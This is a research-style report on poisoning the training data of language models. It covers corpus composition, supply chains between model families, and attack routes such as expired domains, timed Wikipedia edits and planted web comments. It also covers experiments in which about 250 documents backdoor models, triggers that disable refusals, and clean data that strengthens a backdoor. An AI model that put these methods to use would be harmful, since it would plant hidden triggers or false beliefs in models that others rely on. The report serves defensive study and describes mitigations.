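*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large public corpora. Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3. Measured in tokens, Common Crawl's share is smaller, at 76 percent of the mix that Ai2 trained on, and Wikipedia's is 0.04 percent (*SwaFlow*, 2026). Scientific PDFs, which are much longer than the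 average web page, account for about 14 percent. By either measure, someone who could corrupt every page of Wikipedia would control less than a thousandth of Dolma 3.

Corpora built from the same crawl can contain different text, because every developer filters the crawl differently. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls had captured 36 pages of one maze, but a search through more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found only one of them. Its timestamp matched the archived page's to the second, so both copies came from the same visit. FineWeb's language filter had correctly rated the page as English, with a confidence of 0.985, although the text made no sense. Another corpus built from the same crawls might have dropped this page and kept some of the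 other 35.

### Families of models

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, lets publishers record which model a new one started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base model, and most of these were quantizations, which store the same weights at lower precision to save memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. Many trees are similarly broad and shallow near the top, but some models are nearly 40 generations down.

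New text-generating models are increasingly built from one family, Alibaba's Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and what people built from them. The share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations that started from Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. The share that started from Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44 percent to 11 percent. These figures leave out encoders and image generators. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) included models of every kind and found much less concentration. Qwen and DeepSeek together had 14 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, although concentration had begun to rise again after years of decline.

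A model family is also not a single point of failure. The third generation of Qwen alone has 66 models, and a flaw in the weights of one would reach models built on another only if Alibaba had used the same faulty data or procedure for both, or had built one from the other.

The records behind these figures have large gaps. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that publishers had recorded. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 152,246 models on Hugging Face and could link only 39,942, about 26 percent, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they included datasets listed only for a model's ancestors. They also found that only 28 percent of models trained on a dataset with a proper copyright notice kept that notice, and only 6 percent of applications using a model with a proper notice kept the model's. Laufer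 and colleagues found that a model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derived models have documentation labeled as automatically generated.

Secrecy seems to be a minor cause of incomplete documentation. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 65.7 percent of the publishers surveyed blamed time pressure, and 10.5 percent said that details of the base model were proprietary. Either way, the gaps make it harder to find out whether a product is built on a faulty model.

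### Learning from another model's output

Developers also depend on models whose weights they never use, because they have those models write training examples, rewrite web pages, choose which pages to keep and judge answers during reinforcement learning. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built a system that searches papers, code and documentation for these dependencies, then searches the documentation of each model or dataset it finds, and continues upstream. It found hundreds of models and datasets upstream of Olmo 3, and the longest chains it traced had eight steps.

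Across four well-documented releases, the system found 350 links through operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it, and only 28 through model weights. Between 75 and 82 percent of each release's links led to other organisations. The same few model families recur in the wider network, where Qwen models had directly shaped 167 other models and datasets, and Llama models 157. These counts are minimums, because the search can find only links that someone has disclosed. The developers had not known about some of them.

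One chain begins with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which rated web pages for educational value. Hugging Face trained a small classifier on those ratings and used it to select pages for FineMath, a collection of mathematical web text. FineMath was then used to train SmolLM3, whose documentation does not mention Llama. According to *SwaFlow*, FineMath also makes up about 2.6 percent of the tokens in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3, so the same ratings influenced that model too.

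Llama contributed no weights or text to SmolLM3 by this route, but if it systematically underrated some kind of page, SmolLM3 would have seen fewer pages of that kind. A model that writes training examples has a more direct influence, because the next model learns its mistakes as correct answers. Ai2's research assistant DR Tulu was trained partly on examples from another Ai2 system. Adhikesaven and colleagues found from that system's code that it uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, although the main text of the DR Tulu paper names only OpenAI models as the source of its data.

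### From a web page to a product

A single product can combine all of these dependencies. How much anyone can learn about whether a particular web page influenced the answers of a chatbot or coding assistant depends on what the developers have published. Olmo 3, which Ai2 offers in a public demo, is about as open as such products get. Composer 2, the model in the programming tool Cursor, is a more typical commercial case. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued its pre-training on a large body of mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning.

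| Link | Olmo 3 in Ai2's demo | Composer 2 in Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone can look for it in Common Crawl's archive | The same, but only Moonshot knows whether it used that copy |
| Corpus | Anyone can search Dolma 3 | Only Moonshot can search Kimi's corpus, and only Cursor the text it added |
| Base model | Anyone can test the weights, including versions saved during training | Anyone can test Kimi's final weights |
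| Fine-tuned model | Anyone can inspect the weights, data and code | Cursor holds the weights and data; others can read its report |
| Product | Users see the answers | Users see the answers |

Even with Olmo 3, finding the page in Dolma 3 proves only that the model could have learned from it. To show that the page changed an answer, someone would have to retrain the model without that page, which few can afford.

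Outsiders did not know about Cursor's base model at first either. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the Kimi base after users spotted references to it. A Cursor vice president said only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base. That share is a poor measure of what Composer inherited, since all of Cursor's own training started from Kimi's weights. The next version, Composer 2.5, starts from the same model, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists its additional pre-training and fine-tuning data as undisclosed.

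Like Cursor, many other developers keep their data private. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to under 40 percent in 2025.

### Do flaws pass to everything built on a model?

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a large group of researchers at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The paper argues that because such a model has so many uses, many systems will come to depend on the same one. It warns that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream" (quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, 2025). The model's developers cannot easily foresee those defects, because they train it without a particular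 task in mind and understand little of how it works inside.

The Stanford report qualifies that sentence elsewhere, calling for research on how far shared training causes uniform failures and acknowledging that developers might remove a behaviour each time they adapt the model. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), several of the same researchers then tested whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. An applicant whom one system wrongly rejects can try elsewhere, unless the other systems make the same mistake. Sharing training data appeared to make systems more likely to fail the same people. The results for shared base models were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted the models.

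The best-documented accidental fault is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that has appeared in published scientific papers. Gizmodo recounts that it may have begun when software read across two columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls as if they were one line. Mistranslations from Farsi later produced more instances. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced the phrase's spread through language models. Witzenberger told Freethink that models older than OpenAI's GPT-3 did not produce it, but GPT-3 did. ZME Science quotes the team as also finding it in the later GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

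OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and do not build on each other's weights, so the error must have reached both through text. The researchers think Common Crawl is the likely source, but they cannot check this for Claude, whose corpus is private. A later model could also have learned the phrase from an earlier model's output, since other researchers have used chatbots to draft papers and some of those papers now contain it.

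*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models can replicate factual errors in their training text, but that post-training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those errors and train against them, whereas nobody had thought to train against a meaningless term from microscopy. Any system built on a base model can therefore inherit its flaws, but not every flaw persists. Those most likely to persist are the ones nobody is looking for, and an attacker would choose a flaw of that kind.

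### One repair for many, and the copies it misses

Concentration also helps defenders. If thousands of products rest on one model, many people have a reason to examine it, and all users can benefit when one person finds a flaw. The Stanford researchers acknowledged this advantage, which they called leverage. On Hugging Face, for example, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million collections of model files by April 2025, far more than their users could have checked separately. Such scanners check for dangerous code and tampered model designs, but not for behaviour learned from data. Finding the data behind such behaviour requires access to the corpus, which the developers of most popular models no longer provide.

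A model is easiest to repair when everyone uses a single copy, because a company that runs it on its own servers can replace it overnight for every customer. With downloaded models, somebody has to replace each copy separately, and often nobody does. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched for 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as unsafe and found 3,757 of them in the code of more than 5,000 public projects. One was a sentiment classifier much like the shop's, with 655,000 downloads and a file format that can run hidden code when somebody loads the model. Code in 449 projects referred to it, 82 public applications used it, and developers had fine-tuned 24 more models from it, some of which kept the unsafe format. A mention in code does not prove that anybody still runs the model. Nguyen and colleagues also found no sign,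 in any of the usage patterns they extracted, that developers had checked where a model came from.

Fine-tuned models are harder to repair than plain copies. Fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta$ to the base model's weights, so the shop's classifier is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta$. If the publisher releases a corrected base model $\theta'_{\text{base}}$, the classifier does not change. The shop could fine-tune again from the new version, which takes little work if it has kept its labelled reviews. If it used LoRA and stored the update $BA$ separately, it could instead add $BA$ to the new weights, but it would have to test the result because training fitted $BA$ to the old weights. Both options require the shop to know which base model it used and to hear about the repair. In a long chain, every developer between the base model and the product has to update their own model in turn. Repackaged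 copies need replacing too, and three organisations that specialise in repackaging accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data.

Correcting a corpus does not change models already trained on it. Graf and colleagues point out that undoing poisoned pre-training may require retraining from scratch. Even new models may be trained without the correction. Ai2 published Dolma 3 with repeated passages marked for deletion, but did not state how to apply the marks. *SwaFlow* therefore left the passages in, which affected 14.3 percent of the web documents. This left only some duplicated text, but a list of poisoned passages could go unused in the same way. Deleting a bad page from every corpus also would not remove what other people have since written from it. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is now in papers, news articles about those papers and chatbot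 output, and future crawls will collect all three.

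## How poisoned text can reach a pre-training corpus

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" got into language models by accident. Someone who plants text on purpose can't be sure it will get in, because most web pages never become training data. A crawler first has to save the page. The developer's software then has to extract the text, accept it, and keep it when removing duplicates.

### What each stage removes

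Crawlers are programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Many sites block them. Common Crawl's crawler also doesn't run a page's scripts as a browser would, so it misses any text that those scripts load. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes an example in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), its audit of Common Crawl. A network of Chinese public relations firms, known as Glassbridge, runs websites that spread state media under other names. The articles on these sites appear only after a browser runs the scripts, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

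A saved web page contains code, menus, buttons and legal notices as well as the article. Extraction software is meant to keep only the main text. Developers usually choose this software based on how good the resulting model is. *DataComp-LM* (2024), for example, reports that two extraction tools each raised benchmark scores by at least 2.5 points over Common Crawl's ready-made text. But the choice also affects who can contribute to a corpus. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a corpus of German academic websites whose extractor is set to leave out readers' comments, while the extractor behind Dolma 3 keeps most of them.

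For the web part of Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 104 crawls and counted the documents left after each stage.

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling and extraction | Page code and menus | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, garbled or repetitive text, languages other than English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
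| Near-duplicate removal | Copies with small differences, such as another header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Boilerplate that recurs across pages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | Mostly pages with low quality scores | 3.15 billion |

About one document in 80 reached the final training mix. Many of the rest were copies, partly because Common Crawl returns to the same pages. In *RefinedGAW*, exact deduplication removed 86 percent of the extracted documents. Publishing the same page on a thousand sites therefore adds little more to a corpus than publishing it once.

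None of these stages checks whether a page is true. Some opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers deliberately false text and faulty code, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how much of one service's output would pass public filters. Two-thirds of the inspected code samples contained errors such as broken logic, but 93.6 percent of the code passed a standard code-filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary GitHub files. Three text pipelines kept 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 percent of the false text, but most of the rejected pages had failed a formatting rule that genuine technical documentation fails even more often. The filters also kept poisoned datasets from three earlier studies of attacks at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

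### Content that changes at the right moment

An attacker can change the content of some datasets after the developer has selected it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines image collections such as LAION-400M, which consist of captions and web addresses. The maintainers don't distribute the pictures, because of storage costs and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites. Whoever owns a site can put a different picture at the same address, and an attacker can buy a site's domain name if the owner lets it expire. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M.

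Someone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures it hosts but not their captions, which are part of the published list. To test whether changing the pictures alone was enough, Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. They chose ten pictures and a false label for each, then used each picture to replace 1,000 images whose captions contained its false label. The trained model gave six of the ten pictures the false label. The researchers also bought some of the expired domains, answered every request with an error message, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

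Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so a later change to a site doesn't affect the copies it already has. However, any stored copy can include poisoned text that was on the page only briefly. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead of allowing crawlers to copy its live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism, often within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot reaches that article stays in the snapshot permanently.

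Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker with well-timed edits could have altered 6.5 percent of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves. The estimate does not account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit, which would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. On the other hand, it assumes only one attempt per article. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent.

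How much this weakness matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Wikipedia supplied about three-quarters of the words in BERT's training text, so 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's articles would have made up nearly 5 percent of that text. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is far smaller, and the same fraction of articles would make up about 0.003 percent of the corpus.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the datasets what they had found. Six image datasets now publish a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The most popular download program, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the domains the researchers had bought, can now check these hashes and discard pictures that don't match. However, many pictures are lost this way. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023,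 but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, presumably because websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the check optional for this reason. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that the delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 percent. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. In January 2026 the foundation cut its snapshots from two a month to one, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities but doesn't make any single snapshot safer. It also introduced a new export system to improve stability, according to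 *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), which does not mention poisoning. The old system still produces the file of current articles.

### Comments on other people's pages

Many websites let visitors add text to a page by commenting. A comment under a recipe might claim that one brand of kettle is better than another. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would end up in a corpus built like Dolma 3.

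They examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the comments with their own text and then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software. The inserted comments survived extraction in 71.9 percent of cases, and 5.5 percent of the pages that still contained one passed the filters. The overall probability is the product of the three:

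$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Of a million crawled pages, about 34,000 would have comments, and about 24,400 of those would still contain the planted text after extraction. The rule-based filters keep 28.8 percent of these, or about 7,000 pages. The language filter then keeps 40.4 percent, and the quality filter keeps 47.1 percent of the remainder, so about 1,300 pages reach the corpus. Deduplication removed none of them. The planted text had little effect on which pages the filters rejected, since only 7.2 percent of pages with their original comments passed.

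Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 percent is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.13 percent is a share of all crawled pages, while Dolma 3 is a finished corpus from which filters have already removed most pages. An attacker would also reach 0.13 percent only by commenting on every page that has comments. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were sufficient for a backdoor. Graf and colleagues estimate that to place that many in a corpus, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, including those without comments.

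Graf and colleagues simulated the insertion and posted nothing on public websites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters, which would block some of the comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, at most 23 percent accepted them from people without an account. The estimate also covers only one developer's pipeline. An extractor with the *RefinedGAW* setting would stop most of this text at the second stage, but it would discard honest comments too. Graf and colleagues also suggest less drastic measures, such as filtering comments more strictly than the rest of a page, or comparing crawls to find pages with new comments.

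Anyone can pay to place an advertisement on other people's pages, but its text seems unlikely to reach a pre-training corpus. Graf and colleagues found about a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, and none contained a text advertisement. Almost 93 percent were empty placeholders, since advertising networks fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that runs scripts. In 76 percent of the slots, the advertisement loaded in a sealed frame, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's text. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but all of it was filler from the advertising network or stray code.

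Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of planted text by having a model paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time. False claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents. Gibberish survived in 1.2 percent, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0 percent. The fourth kind paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The answer survived in 70.0 percent of documents, but the trigger survived in 6.7 percent.

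Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so it works well against backdoors that depend on an exact odd word, like the one in the shop's classifier. It protects much less against poisoned beliefs. When Graf and colleagues trained models on claims meant to plant such beliefs, without paraphrasing them, the models came to favour the planted brand, although fine-tuning weakened the preference.

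### Attempts outside the laboratory

Several groups already publish bulk text that seems meant for language models. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, cites a French government agency's count of more than 190 sites and later reports of 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators inferred that the network's main purpose was to fill language models' training data rather than to reach human readers, a tactic they called "LLM grooming".

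Such text can affect a chatbot through live web search or through training, and reports often confuse the two. A chatbot that searches the web while it answers can repeat an article published that morning, even if its training data contains nothing similar. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports a finding by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but NewsGuard's own description refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot finds by searching. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) likewise found chatbots citing the network's sites as sources. These findings are good evidence that the network affects chatbots through search, but they provide little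 evidence about what the models learned in training.

An operator can reduce the effect of search without retraining the model by blocking known propaganda sites, but this is only a partial remedy. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because many came from mainstream sites.

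The evidence is weaker for training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the later count is only about 0.002 percent of the roughly two billion pages in a single monthly crawl. DFRLab could not measure any effect on a trained model, because the largest suitable base model it could find, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text that ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

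DFRLab gave the Llama model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word, so the text must have been in its training data. The web archive Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. DFRLab tried the same method on a website from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, and recovered nothing, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. A page in Common Crawl may therefore never reach a model, or may leave no trace that this test can detect. DFRLab did not test whether the model would repeat an article's claims to a user who asked about the subject.

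The protest services have had even less documented success. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found 564 distinct documents from three of their sites in Common Crawl data from the first half of 2026. The tools' developers ran all three sites, and the one independent copy of a false-text service that the researchers checked was not in the archive. The researchers traced only one page into a finished corpus, the Nepenthes maze page in FineWeb.

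The strongest evidence of an effect through training concerns media that governments control openly. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that such control already affects the output of language models through their training data. In two of the studies, commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Models learn from state media in the same way as they learn from poisoned text, although this is not poisoning in the usual sense because state media mostly write for people. Waight and colleagues argue that governments now have more reason to influence models this way deliberately.

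Governments have more influence over the training data in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in the FineWeb corpora, where they made up 17.8 percent of the Uyghur web data. Even for Russian, a widely used language, TildeOpen's developers concluded that their usual filters were not enough. They added filters for topics on which Russian law suppresses other views, because web text on those topics is especially likely to reflect the state's position.

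## How many poisoned examples it takes

Until recently, researchers usually stated the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mostly used 0.1 percent of pre-training tokens. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, calls for 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion. To poison 0.1 percent of those tokens with documents of 1,680 tokens each, an attacker would need about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

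### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on the amount of text the rule recommends, and models of the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained three models with each number.

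Souly and colleagues planted the same behaviour as Zhang and colleagues, in which the model writes gibberish after the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of random choices among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50.

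With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

of the largest model's training data. That is about 600 times less than the 0.1 percent of the earlier experiments. For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035 percent.

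Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed even on the smallest model, where those documents made up about 0.0014 percent of the training data. That is nearly nine times the share that was enough to backdoor the largest model, so the attack should have worked if the share determined success. Souly and colleagues also found that the backdoor appeared in all the models after a similar number of poisoned documents, although the larger models had processed far more clean text by then.

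### Density, order and fine-tuning

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers also released versions saved during training. They used mixtures of clean and poisoned text, this time with a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches occurred, which gave overall poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

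The density of poison within a batch had a smaller effect. Unexpectedly, the attack needed more poisoned examples when more of them were in the same batch. Each batch produces one gradient step, so packing the examples together leaves fewer steps that involve any poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of such steps to learn the behaviour. This is little help to a defender, since poison from the web would normally be spread thinly across batches.

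To test the effect of order, the researchers gave the same poisoned batches to versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. With the step size held constant, all three learned the backdoor after about four batches. The last version had trained on four times as much clean text as the first, but this did not protect it. Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, so the number needed is not always 250, although batches made up entirely of poison are an inefficient way to deliver it. Clean text that came after the poison, however, slowly weakened the backdoor.

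Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They found the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Their conclusion applies to poisoned examples mixed randomly into the data.

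The required number varies widely with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors in models that use software tools, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples in each of 161 fine-tuning runs. No run with fewer than 750 produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too, the poisoned share of the data was a poor predictor of success, since 700-odd examples were not enough even when they made up almost half the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2,500 to 50,000 poisoned pre-training documents planted a complex agent behaviour, but it appeared on at most 1.4 percent of triggered prompts.

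Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose, so 250 is probably near the low end of the number of documents a backdoor needs. Souly and colleagues' models were also small by current standards, especially in training data. The 2026 successor to the diffusion model LLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 46 times as many as the largest model in this experiment. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale. A backdoor in a base model is also useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training, and Souly and colleagues' pre-training backdoors did not survive it in their own small test.

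### Why clean text dilutes a backdoor so little

Clean examples mostly do not contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence against the planted rule. Suppose that a model had one weight $w$ that acted only in the presence of the trigger. Let $v$ be 1 if the trigger is in the input and 0 otherwise, and let the weight add $wv$ to the score of the planted output. If the model gives that output the probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is

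$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = (p - y)\,v,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the text really continues with the planted output and 0 if it does not. On a poisoned example the slope is $p - 1$, which is negative, so the gradient step raises $w$. On a clean example $v$ is 0, the slope is 0, and $w$ stays where it was. A million more clean examples would leave it there too. Only honest text that happens to contain the trigger would push it back down, and a rare trigger leaves little of that.

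A real model has no weight reserved for the trigger, so training on clean text changes weights that the backdoor also uses. Many training recipes also shrink all weights a little at every step. Diluting the poisoned examples with clean text should therefore have some effect, but a much weaker one than if only the percentage of poisoned examples mattered.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example. This could also explain the constant count, if it happens to cancel the effect of the larger models' additional clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data help separate the two explanations, because the clean text increased fourfold while the model size stayed the same. The attack worked about equally well across these runs, so clean text has little effect by itself, at least over that range.

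This reasoning applies much less to poisoned beliefs. Planted pages compete with every honest page on the subject, so their share should matter more.

### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can make a backdoor appear.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German. They then had it continue lists of numbers in response to prompts in which the user gave a particular first name. They kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. The clean examples were number lists that the ordinary model wrote for users who gave a different name or no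 name.

A model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered everyday questions in German, even when the prompt included the name. When Clarke and colleagues mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts with the name and to none without it. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean data, at most 4 percent of answers were in German.

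They also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0 percent with no poisoned examples, peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned, and was 0 percent again when all were.

The second example, a small classifier for handwritten digits, involves no subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled, unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The researchers tested whether the classifier would label patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although it had never been trained on any. It did so for 9.8 percent of the test images. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5 percent. Adding 9,000 more unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 percent, so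 the effect depended on which digits were added.

Every 0 to 4 in the data had both a patch and the label 7, so the classifier could fit those examples equally well by learning "low digits are 7s" or "patched digits are 7s". Adding ordinary low digits with correct labels rules out the first rule. The patch almost always turned a 0 to 4 into a 7 with or without this clean data, but the clean data affected whether the backdoor spread to other digits.

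### A regression with two explanations

Clarke and colleagues model this ambiguity with a simple regression that represents each training example by two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Poisoned examples have both features and show the trait, such as a tendency towards German. Clean examples have only the task and don't show the trait. The regression divides the trait between the two features, and a penalty on large coefficients keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original.

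The penalty has the same effect as adding some imaginary examples without the trait, $a$ of them with only the task and $c$ with only the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. The task affects the whole prompt and answer while the trigger is only a name, so a small change to the weights is enough to link the trait to the task. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that the regression assigns to the trigger is

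$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for clean data that is unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The invented values $a = 1$, $c = 9$ and $q = 1$ make the arithmetic easy:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share assigned to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 10 | 90 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 10% |
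| 1 | 90 | 10% |

In the first row, the regression assigns 83 percent of the trait to the task and leaves 8 percent unexplained. An everyday question doesn't involve continuing a list of numbers, so a trait linked to that task doesn't show up in conversation. Adding 90 clean examples makes the task a bad explanation, so the regression assigns much of the trait to the trigger instead. Adding 80 more poisoned examples barely helps, because they contain the same ambiguity. The last row shows that a single poisoned example is too few, however good the contrast.

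Other experiments support this explanation. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, no model answered in German. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data, which corresponds to a $q$ near 0, also brought the rate to 0 percent. An instruction to answer in German shifts the model's internal vectors in a particular direction, and they then measured how far training had shifted the vectors in that direction. Training on the poison alone shifted them 100 units with the name and 51 with other names. Training on the mixture shifted them 600 units with the name and about 30 without it.

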